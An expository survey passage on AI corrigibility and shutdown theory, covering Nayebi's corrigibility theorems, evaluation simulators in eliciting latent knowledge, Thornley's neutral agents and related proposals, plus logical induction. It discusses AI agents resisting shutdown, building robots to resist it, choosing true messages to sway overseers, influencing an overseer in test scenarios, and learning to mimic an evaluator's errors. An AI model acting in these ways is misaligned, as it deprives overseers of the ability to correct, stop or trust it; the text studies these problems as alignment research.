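| Item in the 2015 list | What Nayebi secures | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason to shut down after a press | The agent always asks before acting | The rules of the game carry out a refusal, so the agent never has to choose to obey |
| 2. No reason to prevent a press | It never disables the switch, and its messages are true | It can still choose the true message most likely to win approval |
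| 3. No reason to cause a press | It never switches itself off, and its messages are true | It can still choose the true message most likely to bring a refusal |
| 4. Successors that obey | They inherit the agent's objectives | Nayebi assumes this in defining how the agent creates them |
| 5. Otherwise maximise U_N | It pursues its task after meeting the other objectives | It acts only with permission |

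The differences in items 2 and 3 are the most serious. In the proof, once the agent is waiting, truthful and low-impact, it chooses whichever true message leads to the best expected result for its task, given how the person tends to respond. Suppose the warehouse agent can report either that 60 parcels are ready to go or that its sorting arm has a fault, and that both reports are true and have the same measured impact. If the task is to deliver parcels, the agent reports the parcels. It has a reason to prevent a shutdown and acts on it, which the 2015 wording forbids.

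Nayebi replies in the revision that the low-impact objective blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. This may cover the worst cases, depending on what the impact measure tracks, but it doesn't cover reversible harm.

A further theorem extends the result to many rounds and to objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. It bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an excessive impact. The proof holds only if each safety margin exceeds the largest total loss that a change now could cause across all later rounds. For deference, Nayebi notes that a larger weight can make the margin large enough only if the discount factor γ, the value of a reward relative to the same reward one step earlier, is below one half. Otherwise, the theorem requires a tighter limit on later rewards.

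The low-impact objective makes the condition stricter still, because its margin is at most its own weight, α₄. The bound on later losses is more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), since it adds up all the weights, three of which are larger than α₄. So the margins can all hold only if γ is below one ninth, which means the agent would value a parcel at the next step less than a ninth as much as a parcel now. A sharper proof might allow a larger γ, but this one covers only extremely impatient agents. Thornley's third theorem suggested that impatience makes safety easier and usefulness harder.

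Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program eventually stops. A general test for misbehaviour would therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which is the halting problem and is known to be unsolvable. The result doesn't rule out verifying a particular agent, or one designed to be easy to check, and it doesn't bear on whether the five desiderata can hold together.

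### Corrigible and still harmful

Two examples are enough to prove that two properties are independent, one with only the first property and one with only the second. Nayebi gives such a pair for corrigibility and benefit to people.

In the first case, letting the agent act is worth −2 to people and switching it off is worth −1. The agent asks permission, tells the truth and would accept a refusal, but its overseer approves everything. The result is −2, even though the agent has met every item that applies to a single round. In the second case, letting the agent act is worth a small positive amount and switching it off is worth 0. The agent disables its switch and acts without asking, so people benefit even though the agent isn't corrigible.

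The shutdown list therefore cannot guarantee a good result without further conditions. Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions, and the first example meets neither. A vigilant overseer would have switched the agent off, but that would only have raised the result to −1. For a good result, switching the agent off must also be harmless, as caution requires.

### Perfect feedback and the evaluation simulator

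For eliciting latent knowledge, Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about training on feedback. One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels snippets of code, and the model gets a reward when its answer matches the label. The developers hope that it will also judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

An honest model would give its own best guess, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer it expects the engineer to give. The evaluation simulator generalizes ARC's human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

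Theorem 5.1 covers training in which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, meaning ones the model can predict. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 snippets and always overlooks one kind of bug, which 50 of them contain. A model that recognises the bug and reports it matches 950 labels, while an evaluation simulator matches all 1,000. A fully capable model gets the highest reward available, so it must be the simulator. If tiredness instead made the engineer mislabel 50 snippets at random, the model couldn't predict which ones. Its best guess at each label would still be the truth, so honesty would not lower its expected reward.

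This theorem needs some technical assumptions, including that the model's answers affect only its reward. Friedl and colleagues use these assumptions to show that a sufficiently capable model has an accurate picture of its environment. Without that step, the model might share the engineer's blind spot, in which case its wrong answers would be honest mistakes.

In Theorem 5.2, the engineer now labels every training snippet correctly and makes mistakes only on harder code outside training. The proof compares two goals, giving the correct answer and giving the engineer's answer. Because the engineer is always right in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals there. A model that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, but it repeats the engineer's errors on the harder code, where the two goals can require different answers. If the training method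 does not favour one perfectly performing model over another, it may produce this one.

Economists have ways to remove the incentive to lie. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by misstating what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that these methods work by giving people a reason to be honest on each occasion, since the auctioneer hands over the object. But developers want a model that stays honest even when no reward depends on its answer.

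### How much the theorem rules out

The assumption to examine in Theorem 5.2 is indifference, because much of the conclusion follows directly from it. Indifference means that a method may produce any model with a perfect score, so if a dishonest model can get a perfect score, the method may produce it. The theorem adds a proof that such a model exists even when the feedback is perfect.

Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as ruling out any guarantee from feedback that depends only on behaviour, which is slightly broader than the theorem itself. A method could use only such feedback and still favour one of two models with equal scores, perhaps because gradient descent finds the simpler one first. They define indifference by what the developers know, so such a tendency escapes the theorem only when developers understand it well enough to rely on it. The theorem also gives no probability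 for the bad result. Training might produce an honest model nearly every time, which would fall short of ARC's worst-case guarantee but still be very useful.

Another assumption is that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes the ontology mismatch that worried ARC, in which the model's picture of the world has nothing corresponding to "diamond". The assumption hardly weakens the negative result, because it makes the developers' task easier. If feedback can't guarantee honesty when both sides use the same variables, there is little reason to expect it to when they don't. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, and Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something absent from the model's picture.

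ARC suspected in 2022 that better data alone could never be enough, and Theorem 5.2 proves this for indifferent methods. Even if every label in the training set is corrected, the simulator still gets a perfect score. More data would help only if it included correctly labeled cases that the evaluator would otherwise get wrong, and for latent knowledge, nobody can label those cases.

The theorem does not rule out methods that use evidence other than the model's answers, such as the Alignment Research Center's anomaly detection, which relies on the model's internal structure. An honest model and an evaluation simulator can give identical answers throughout training and still differ in how they produce them.

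## Deciding which property or assumption to give up

A proof that some desiderata conflict shows that something must be given up, but not what. The problem may be one of the desiderata, its wording, or an assumption that nobody thought of as part of the list.

### Four symptoms and two tests

| What happens | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A bad solution meets every item | An item is missing | Add the weakest property that excludes it |
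| A good solution fails an item | The item is unreasonable | Delete or narrow it |
| The items conflict in one formal setting but not in another | A background assumption was wrong | Change the setting and keep the items |
| Informed people disagree over whether a proposal meets an item | The wording is too loose | Define the disputed word or split the item |

The argument about Holtman's agent was partly of the last kind, because the two sides meant different machines by successors that "obey shutdown commands".

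People often disagree about which solutions are good, so it helps to ask two questions about a doubtful item. The first is what harm dropping it would do. If nobody can describe a bad system that the other items would let through, the item serves no purpose. The second is whether people want the item for itself or as a stand-in for something else. A rule that warehouse robots must never exceed walking pace is probably a stand-in for "the robots must not injure anyone", and it needlessly excludes a fast robot behind a fence. Stand-ins can still be useful, because an inspector can measure speed today but learns about injuries only after they happen.

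### A conflict that went away

A case from outside alignment shows how much can depend on the formal setting. Clustering means sorting points into groups so that points close to each other end up together. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treated a clustering method as a function that takes the distances between points and returns one grouping. He asked for three properties:

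- scale invariance: measuring in miles instead of kilometres doesn't change the grouping;
- richness: for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it;
- consistency: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

No function has all three properties. Richness implies that there is one map on which the function puts every point in its own group, and another on which it puts all the points in one group. If we shrink the first map until every distance on it is smaller than the matching distance on the second, the points stay in separate groups by scale invariance. If we then stretch each distance to match the second map, the points stay separate by consistency, because every distance is between points in different groups. But the result is the second map, on which the function puts all the points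 in one group, so we have a contradiction.

Ben-David and Ackerman (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, applied similar axioms to a different object, a score for how good a given grouping is. Consistency now means a grouping's score must not fall when its groups become tighter and further apart. Richness requires every grouping, except the two trivial ones in Kleinberg's proof, to score highest for some distances. The conflict also arises between less extreme groupings, so exempting those two is not what removes it. They found several measures that satisfy all the axioms.

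Suppose three villages lie 10 kilometres apart, and a clustering function treats each as a group. Then one village moves 1,000 kilometres away. Two groups now seem natural, one with the distant village and one with the other two, but Kleinberg's consistency still requires the function to return three. A quality measure only has to score the three-group answer no lower than before, so the two-group answer may now score higher.

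In the new setting, the rule "return the grouping with the highest score" is still a clustering function of Kleinberg's kind, so his theorem applies to it, and the property it gives up is his strong form of consistency. The village example suggests that this property was unreasonable to require. So a faulty background assumption and an unreasonable item can be two descriptions of the same problem, and anyone who removes a conflict by changing the setting should check which requirement has been dropped.

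### Preferences only between equal lifetimes

One assumption that could be dropped from Thornley's theorems is completeness, the assumption that an agent with no preference between two options is exactly indifferent between them. Theorists assume complete preferences because they seem to go with competence, not because anyone wants them for their own sake.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, keeps his list of desiderata and drops completeness. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), and to have many of them. A trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time before shutdown. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

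For example, the fact-finding agent could lack a preference in at most 6 of its 36 pairs of runs, while a POST agent has no preference in any of the 36. The POST agent can still prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long.

Thornley argues that we shouldn't expect such an agent to toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown, because an agent in the wider world never chooses between guaranteed lifetimes. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown and not resisting a 99% chance, but early and late shutdown remain possible either way. A competent agent wouldn't give any lifetime a probability of exactly zero, because then no evidence could change its mind and it would bet any amount against that lifetime.

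For choices of this sort, Thornley relies on a principle that he illustrates with ice cream. A shop awards a free flavour by spinning a wheel, and a customer doesn't mind which flavour comes up. That customer won't pay the shopkeeper a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown won't pay to shift the odds between them. Thornley calls this neutrality. In his example, resisting costs an agent one paperclip:

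| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if it is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each lifetime and allows shutdown, because that is better in both cases.

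Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better if shutdown comes early and the other if it comes late. Suppose an agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or invest and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. With a few more assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ *u*ₗ(X) > Σ *u*ₗ(Y),

where *u*ₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given a lifetime of length *l*, and the sum runs over all the possible lengths. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given its choice, and that factor is what gives it a reason to change the probability. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2, and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any given moment. They would still save for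 retirement, but wouldn't pay for a bodyguard.

A neutral agent takes early shutdown into account, and its designers can decide how much weight to give each lifetime. This is in one respect an improvement on utility indifference, which has an agent invest even for a future it will almost certainly not see.

### How much of the list survives

The proof that neutral agents allow shutdown applies only where resisting has a downside for the agent. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, since resisting uses up time, energy or computing power. An exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

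Thornley is also not very worried about successors, because the easiest way for an agent to make new agents is to copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. This seems right for copies but not for other machines. The builder of construction-site software would still save 0.01 by leaving out the code that obeys the button, because the saving is the same for every lifetime. Omitting that code violates the 2015 list but not Thornley's.

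The fault that Soares and colleagues found using a coin and a mechanical arm also recurs. In Thornley's version, an agent is about to learn whether a coin has landed heads, and heads would let it earn $3 late in its life. It can first build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf after heads. With early shutdown, the agent has earned $2 whether or not it built the robot. With late shutdown, it expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes a late shutdown more likely to follow heads. A neutral agent builds the robot if it costs nothing but not if it costs $1, and by the same arithmetic the break-even price is about 42 cents. Thornley accepts that this is a downside but expects such commitments to be expensive and the cheapest ones to be easy for people to notice. These are predictions about the agent's circumstances that his theorem doesn't guarantee.

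A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it keeps running, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work earns the user $100 on average, and theft earns $3. The agent still steals, because theft earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people switch it off, retrain it to care about the law and try again. This is a good answer for mistakes that people survive and notice, but it doesn't help if the first reckless act does permanent damage.

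### Training a neutral agent

To train agents of this kind, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that makes repetition less profitable. The agent plays the same small game many times. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths, and suppose the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third, collecting everything in another long run earns 0.9, while doing so in a short run earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved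 that the best it can do is choose each length equally often, at random, and collect as much as possible in each.

They tested this on simple agents in a single gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves and collects coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the result holds on boards the agent has never seen. On one of their boards, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and gave a small language model similar choices in words. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the episode length it has chosen. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks two lengths equally often.

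| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model (Llama-3.2-3B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

An agent that picked one length 79% of the time would score about 0.74 on neutrality, so the gridworld agents were far from choosing evenly between lengths, though they came much closer than the ordinary agents. The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better on the boards they trained on and worse on new ones, so choosing randomly may have kept the other agents from memorising particular boards.

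One experiment came closer to the shutdown problem. In 100 written scenarios, the language model could influence a human overseer, which reduced oversight but brought a higher expected reward. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the neutral one 47%. The drop is large, but a fully neutral agent would never have influenced the overseer, because leaving the overseer alone earned more for any given lifetime. A rate near 50% suggests that the model had learned to pick at random when a prompt offers a choice about its lifetime. Thornley said a competent agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether agents trained this way satisfy Neutrality+ in uncertain environments. Until somebody does, the step from POST to shutdownable behaviour depends on the proofs.

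### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects to how Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness. On the board with two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the far coin is worth 100, the totals are 100 and 51, and the gap grows without limit as that coin's value rises. With two possible run lengths, the neutral agent loses less than half the total, but with ten lengths and a valuable coin only in the longest, the loss could approach 90%. Thorstad calls this a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Cullen and colleagues agree that expected coins would better match the ordinary sense of "useful", but they rejected that measure because scoring well on it requires always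 choosing the longer run, which is the preference they want to remove.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they shouldn't pay because they will be better off with the money whether or not they are in jail. The tax dodger overlooks the fact that paying would keep them out of jail. Thornley answers a similar comparison by arguing that the tax dodger makes a mistake because they would rather be free and poorer than in jail and richer. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This clears the agent of irrationality, but its owner prefers 100 coins to 2 and still bears the loss.

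A better reply is that the random choices belong to training. A deployed agent with Neutrality+ doesn't choose at random, and it makes long-term investments, but it won't spend resources to prolong its own operation. In Thorstad's example, all the extra coins come from a button that delays shutdown, and any agent that meets the desideratum against preventing shutdown has to give up gains of that kind. An owner who wants a longer run can extend it. Much of the tax in this example therefore comes from the list of desiderata, and giving up completeness only makes it visible. The loss in the thief example does come from neutrality, because no desideratum calls for an agent that throws away $100 by getting itself switched off.

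Thorstad would reply that the list is too broad. His version requires an agent to accept shutdown requests, and not to prevent them, only when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent may therefore press the delay button to collect coins. This restriction suits his purpose of examining arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival. It does badly on the first test as a specification for a designer, because a warehouse agent could cut its wire over any fault that wouldn't lead to an existential catastrophe. It also requires somebody to know which circumstances are catastrophic, and the agent that most needs to be shut down may be the one that has misjudged this.

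Thorstad also doubts another background assumption, the indifference to button manipulation in Thornley's first theorem. He adds a step at which a person can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it defied the request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. If advanced agents are like that, the assumption fails and completeness can be kept. But the shutdown button is there in case the agent's training went wrong, and training might fail to instil respect for human wishes. Thorstad replies that an agent would have to be very badly flawed, not merely imperfect, to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That may well be true of most agents, but a designer who wants a safeguard against the rest can't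 assume it.

### Letting the agent seek shutdown

Thorstad's list also leaves out the ban on causing shutdown requests. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go much further and make shutdown the agent's only final goal. People then put obstacles between the agent and shutdown, and remove them in return for work. For example, if they fear that an AI will learn to hack, they could lock its shutdown button in a safe protected by a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once it has finished its tasks. If the AI learns to break the code first, it uses this ability to switch itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for the dangerous skill.

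Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages. Shutdown is much easier to define than human flourishing, for example as computing power falling below a threshold. And an agent that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep counting them forever to be sure it has succeeded, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do any more checking.

In their example, an AI that should be drawing cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, which is the kind of behavior the ban on causing shutdown was meant to prevent. They suggest treating this as a fault in the obstacles and trying again, perhaps with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI with almost no computing power for a while, so that misbehaving is a poor way to reach its goal. Repeated attempts are safe only if the AI has no worse way of getting attention than producing unpleasant pictures. Making shutdown easy to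 reach would remove the incentive to misbehave, but the AI would then have no reason to do the work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design of this type as an agent that shuts down immediately if it can.

Goldstein and Robinson also consider using such agents only during development, then deploying an AI with an ordinary goal. This avoids the loss of usefulness but gives up the tripwire in deployment, where people would most want it. There are stranger risks in how an agent might interpret "shutdown". If it regarded every copy of itself as the same individual, it might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of them had stopped. They acknowledge that the agent might also resist attempts to change its goal, so it need not be corrigible.

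The proposal moves most of the difficulty from the agent's goal to its surroundings, where people have to keep designing obstacles that an increasingly capable agent can't get around. The two tests point to a smaller change. People seem to want the ban on causing shutdown only to stop the agent from creating reasons to switch it off, but the ban also rules out honestly reporting a fault the agent already has. An item that forbids creating or inventing such reasons, but allows reporting them, would meet Thorstad's complaint and still exclude the AI with the disturbing pictures. It would need a definition of "create", but that wording problem is easier to accept than an agent whose goal is to be shut down.

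### Putting obedience on a higher level

Another way to keep the items is to change how the agent weighs them. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, which means that enough of a less valuable thing always outweighs a more valuable one. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 parcels, an agent that could deliver 1,001 by disobeying will disobey. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, proposes giving up this property. The agent first compares its options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no number of parcels can outweigh obedience. Nayebi's ranked objectives are meant to have a similar effect using ordinary numbers, but this works only while the possible gains from the task stay within a known limit.

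Benavoli and colleagues trace the original conflict to a further assumption, that what a person wants regarding shutdown doesn't depend on the instruction they give. Under it, total utility is a fixed value for shutting down plus a value for the task, and the agent generally prefers either to be off or to be on. They instead assume that a person who says "shut down" wants the machine off and a person who says "stay on" wants it running.

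Their case against completeness rests on gaps in human preferences, which the machine needs to represent, whereas Thornley's concerns gaps that designers put into the machine on purpose. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and force people to choose even when they find the answers impossible to compare. Someone in that position may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A machine that learns from these choices will model that person as irrational, which gives it less reason to defer to them.

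Strict priority settles what the agent does once it has an instruction, but doesn't stop it from caring which instruction comes. An agent that hears "stay on" can obey and also deliver its parcels, while one that hears "shut down" can only obey. The two situations are equal on the higher level, but the first is better on the lower, so the higher level must also rule out manipulating which instruction comes. Strict priority also behaves badly under uncertainty. If nothing on the lower level can compensate for a loss on the higher one, the agent should give up every parcel to raise its chance of obeying from 99.99% to 99.991%. Soares and colleagues rejected "at all costs" for successors because of this sort of behaviour. A designer could stop counting such tiny differences, but would then have to say how large a difference matters, which brings back the exchange rate between the levels.

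### Does anyone need perfection?

Some authors give up on the whole list. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that machine learning can't produce AI that is both safe and highly capable. The paper presents five mathematical barriers, including that safe systems are vanishingly rare among all possible systems and that checking whether a system is safe is computationally intractable. Yao calls a system perfectly safe if none of its outputs does any harm, whatever the input.

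That property is easy to achieve on its own. On most views of harm, a program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" has it. Rarity is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because training isn't a random search. Yao shows that, under certain conditions, safe systems have zero volume in the space of possible systems, but the number 2 also has zero width on the number line, and anyone can write it down. The result about checking, like Nayebi's about deciding corrigibility, doesn't rule out systems designed to be easy to check.

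Yao's central argument is that people use machine learning because they can't write out all the rules, but teaching a rule safely requires examples that cover it completely, which only someone who had written out the rule could supply. The weak premise is that the examples must be complete. Thorstad, responding to a different argument, points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. This kind of generalisation sometimes fails, but Yao's argument holds only if generalisation is worthless without complete examples.

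The demand for perfection comes from a theorem about risk. As AI grows more capable, a catastrophe could do more damage, so society tolerates a smaller chance of one, and Yao concludes that the permitted error rate approaches zero. This doesn't follow from the stated assumptions, which require only that more error never makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose errors on up to 1% of inputs cause no catastrophes because they are all minor or somebody catches them. Then the permitted error rate never has to fall below 1%, however little risk society accepts. The conclusion requires the further assumption that every error, however small, brings some chance of catastrophe. Even then, the permitted rate is above zero for any system that anyone could build.

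Yao anticipates part of this and argues that the barriers also apply when a small error rate is allowed, at most one in a billion. But an error here means any harmful output, so a system that gives slightly bad advice on one input in a thousand would exceed the limit by a factor of a million, even though it might never come close to causing a disaster.

So perfection fails the second test. People want to avoid catastrophe, and an AI that never errs is one way to do that, as are monitoring, limited permissions and a working off switch. Strictness is justified for some desiderata, because a hostile user, or a capable agent with bad goals, will look for the one input in a billion where a safeguard fails. That supports requiring an agent to have no reason to resist shutdown, but not requiring every answer to be harmless.

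Yao ends with three options: limit what AI can do, accept some risk that nobody can eliminate, or find new methods that don't depend on checking behaviour against a specification. People already accept such risk with aircraft and medicines, and doing so here means dropping the desideratum that caused the problem. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) turns this approach into a method by pairing each impossibility result with the consequence of crossing the limit and a rule for designing within it. For example, when a system looks up documents in several stages before answering, no single score can show which stage has failed, so the rule is to use at least as many independent measures as stages.

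## Weakening properties until they can be met

When desiderata conflict, dropping one often gives up more than necessary. If no fleet of robots can deliver every parcel by noon, a warehouse owner can ask for 95% by noon, or for all by two o'clock. Both requests are weaker than the original by a clear amount. Researchers have weakened desiderata in similar ways for probabilities of unproved mathematical statements, for estimates that rest on informal arguments, and for reward models used to train language models.

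### Uncertainty about mathematics

Suppose someone knows that a computer is checking whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but hasn't seen the answer. They could work it out by thinking for long enough, without observing anything more. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In formal logic, any statement implies every true statement, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

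In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wanted a method that assigns probabilities to logical statements and refines them over time. It wasn't clear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so they collected 17 desiderata from earlier work. The first is that a computer can carry out the method. The second is that the probabilities the method approaches, given unlimited time, are logically consistent. The sixth is that no statement's probability gets stuck at 0 without a disproof or at 1 without a proof.

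Item 13 concerns general statements, such as "this program never stops". Watching the program for a million steps checks a million instances, but it could still stop at the next step. Item 13 requires that the probability the reasoner assigns to a true statement of this kind approach 1 as the reasoner checks more instances, whether or not a proof exists, which sounds like ordinary learning from experience.

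Garrabrant and colleagues note that items 1, 2 and 13 can't all hold. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had found a closely related conflict at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that a reasoner that becomes certain of true general statements and meets some plausible consistency requirements must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some true statements of the form "for every x there is a y".

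This happens, for example, with a sentence about its own probability. Let S be "for every level above zero and every day, the reasoner's probability for S is below that level on some later day".

1. Suppose S is false. Then from some day on, the reasoner's probability for S never drops below some level, say 5%.
2. "It never drops below 5% from that day on" is then a true general statement, and the reasoner can check it one day at a time. By item 13, the reasoner approaches certainty about it.
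3. That statement implies that S is false, so even a minimally consistent reasoner's probability for S falls towards 0. This contradicts step 1, so S must be true.
4. If the reasoner's probability for S settles down at all, it therefore settles at 0.

The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. Item 6 forbids this, because a true sentence has no valid disproof.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines a stronger demand, the Gaifman condition. It requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that at least one of the first *n* numbers has it. Together with two basic axioms, this requires every true statement of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true statements,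 so no computer can produce estimates that converge to these probabilities.

Mercier and colleagues also found that deleting the Gaifman condition would not have been enough, because the two basic axioms, as earlier authors had written them, already implied it. They did so by assuming that every possible world contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. So Mercier and colleagues rewrote the axioms to require certainty only about what one can prove. Anyone who weakens one item on a list should check whether the other items still imply the original version.

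### A market that fast traders can't beat

Consistency in the limit is too weak by itself. Suppose a slow program will output either 0 or 1. A reasoner could assign 100% probability to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the program finishes, correct itself then, and still be consistent in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) considers a stricter requirement, which it credits to Demski, that on day *n* the reasoner be certain of every theorem with a proof of length *n* or less. This requirement doesn't specify what the reasoner should believe before it has a proof.

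Garrabrant and colleagues found an answer by treating probabilities as prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner's probability for the statement is 50%, anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents.

If the reasoner prices each of the slow program's two possible outputs at 60 cents, a trader who sells one share of each takes in $1.20 and will owe only $1, a gain of 20 cents. One such mistake does little harm, but if the reasoner repeats it for input after input, the trader's profit grows without limit. Similarly, if the reasoner prices "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every *n*, a trader who keeps selling these shares makes an average of 20 cents per share, because about one digit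 in ten is a 7.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if, very roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (a standard measure of efficiency) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. This weakens the older standard from the Dutch book argument, that a rational person never accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Nobody with limited time to think can meet the older standard, because a bookmaker who knows just one mathematical fact that they don't can offer them bets that are sure to lose. The new criterion covers only efficient strategies and allows any finite loss.

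Each day, the algorithm in "Logical Induction" tries to satisfy the criterion by combining a growing number of trading strategies into one "supertrader" and looking for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only items 1 and 12, and proved that items 2 to 11 follow. People who treat corrigibility as one disposition similarly hope that the other properties they want will follow from it, but they lack the proofs that exist for logical induction.

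| Items | What they ask for | How far a logical inductor meets them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A computer can carry out the method | Fully |
| 2 | The beliefs it approaches are consistent | In the limit |
| 3–5 | Roughly consistent beliefs before proof, sensible use of statistics, calibration | Eventually |
| 6–8 | No unproved statement or consistent theory ruled out; predictions as good as an ideal predictor's | In the limit |
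| 9–11 | Roughly Bayesian updating, knowledge of its own beliefs, trust in its future beliefs | Eventually |
| 12 | Nobody can exploit it in practice | Through the criterion itself |
| 13 | Growing certainty about true general statements | Not at all; the items it does meet rule this out |
| 14–15 | Efficient running, and thinking first about what matters for a decision | Not at all |
| 16–17 | Good answers about impossible suppositions, credit for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

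If "this program never stops" is true but has no proof, a logical inductor's probability for it settles strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor won't become certain of it however long it runs.

Requiring good behaviour only "eventually" is a large concession. A logical inductor whose prices were replaced with nonsense for the first million days would still satisfy the criterion, because traders could make only a finite profit in that time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly good behaviour emerges are poor, and they call the algorithm impractical.

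Mercier and colleagues are harsher about guarantees of this kind. Under their rewritten axioms, a computer can approach suitable probabilities in the limit but can never compute them to a known accuracy. They consider this as useless to finite reasoners as having no method. Statisticians also rely on limits, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. The objection seems right about the items that hold only in the limit, but it is weaker against the others, because a logical inductor learns many patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. Mercier and colleagues suggest trying a much weaker requirement, that a reasoner be certain of B if it has learned both A and that A implies B.

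### Estimates that arguments can change

ARC has worked on a related list. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduces the heuristic estimator, a procedure that estimates a mathematical quantity and revises the estimate as people supply arguments, which need not be proofs. At the time, ARC described the problem as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

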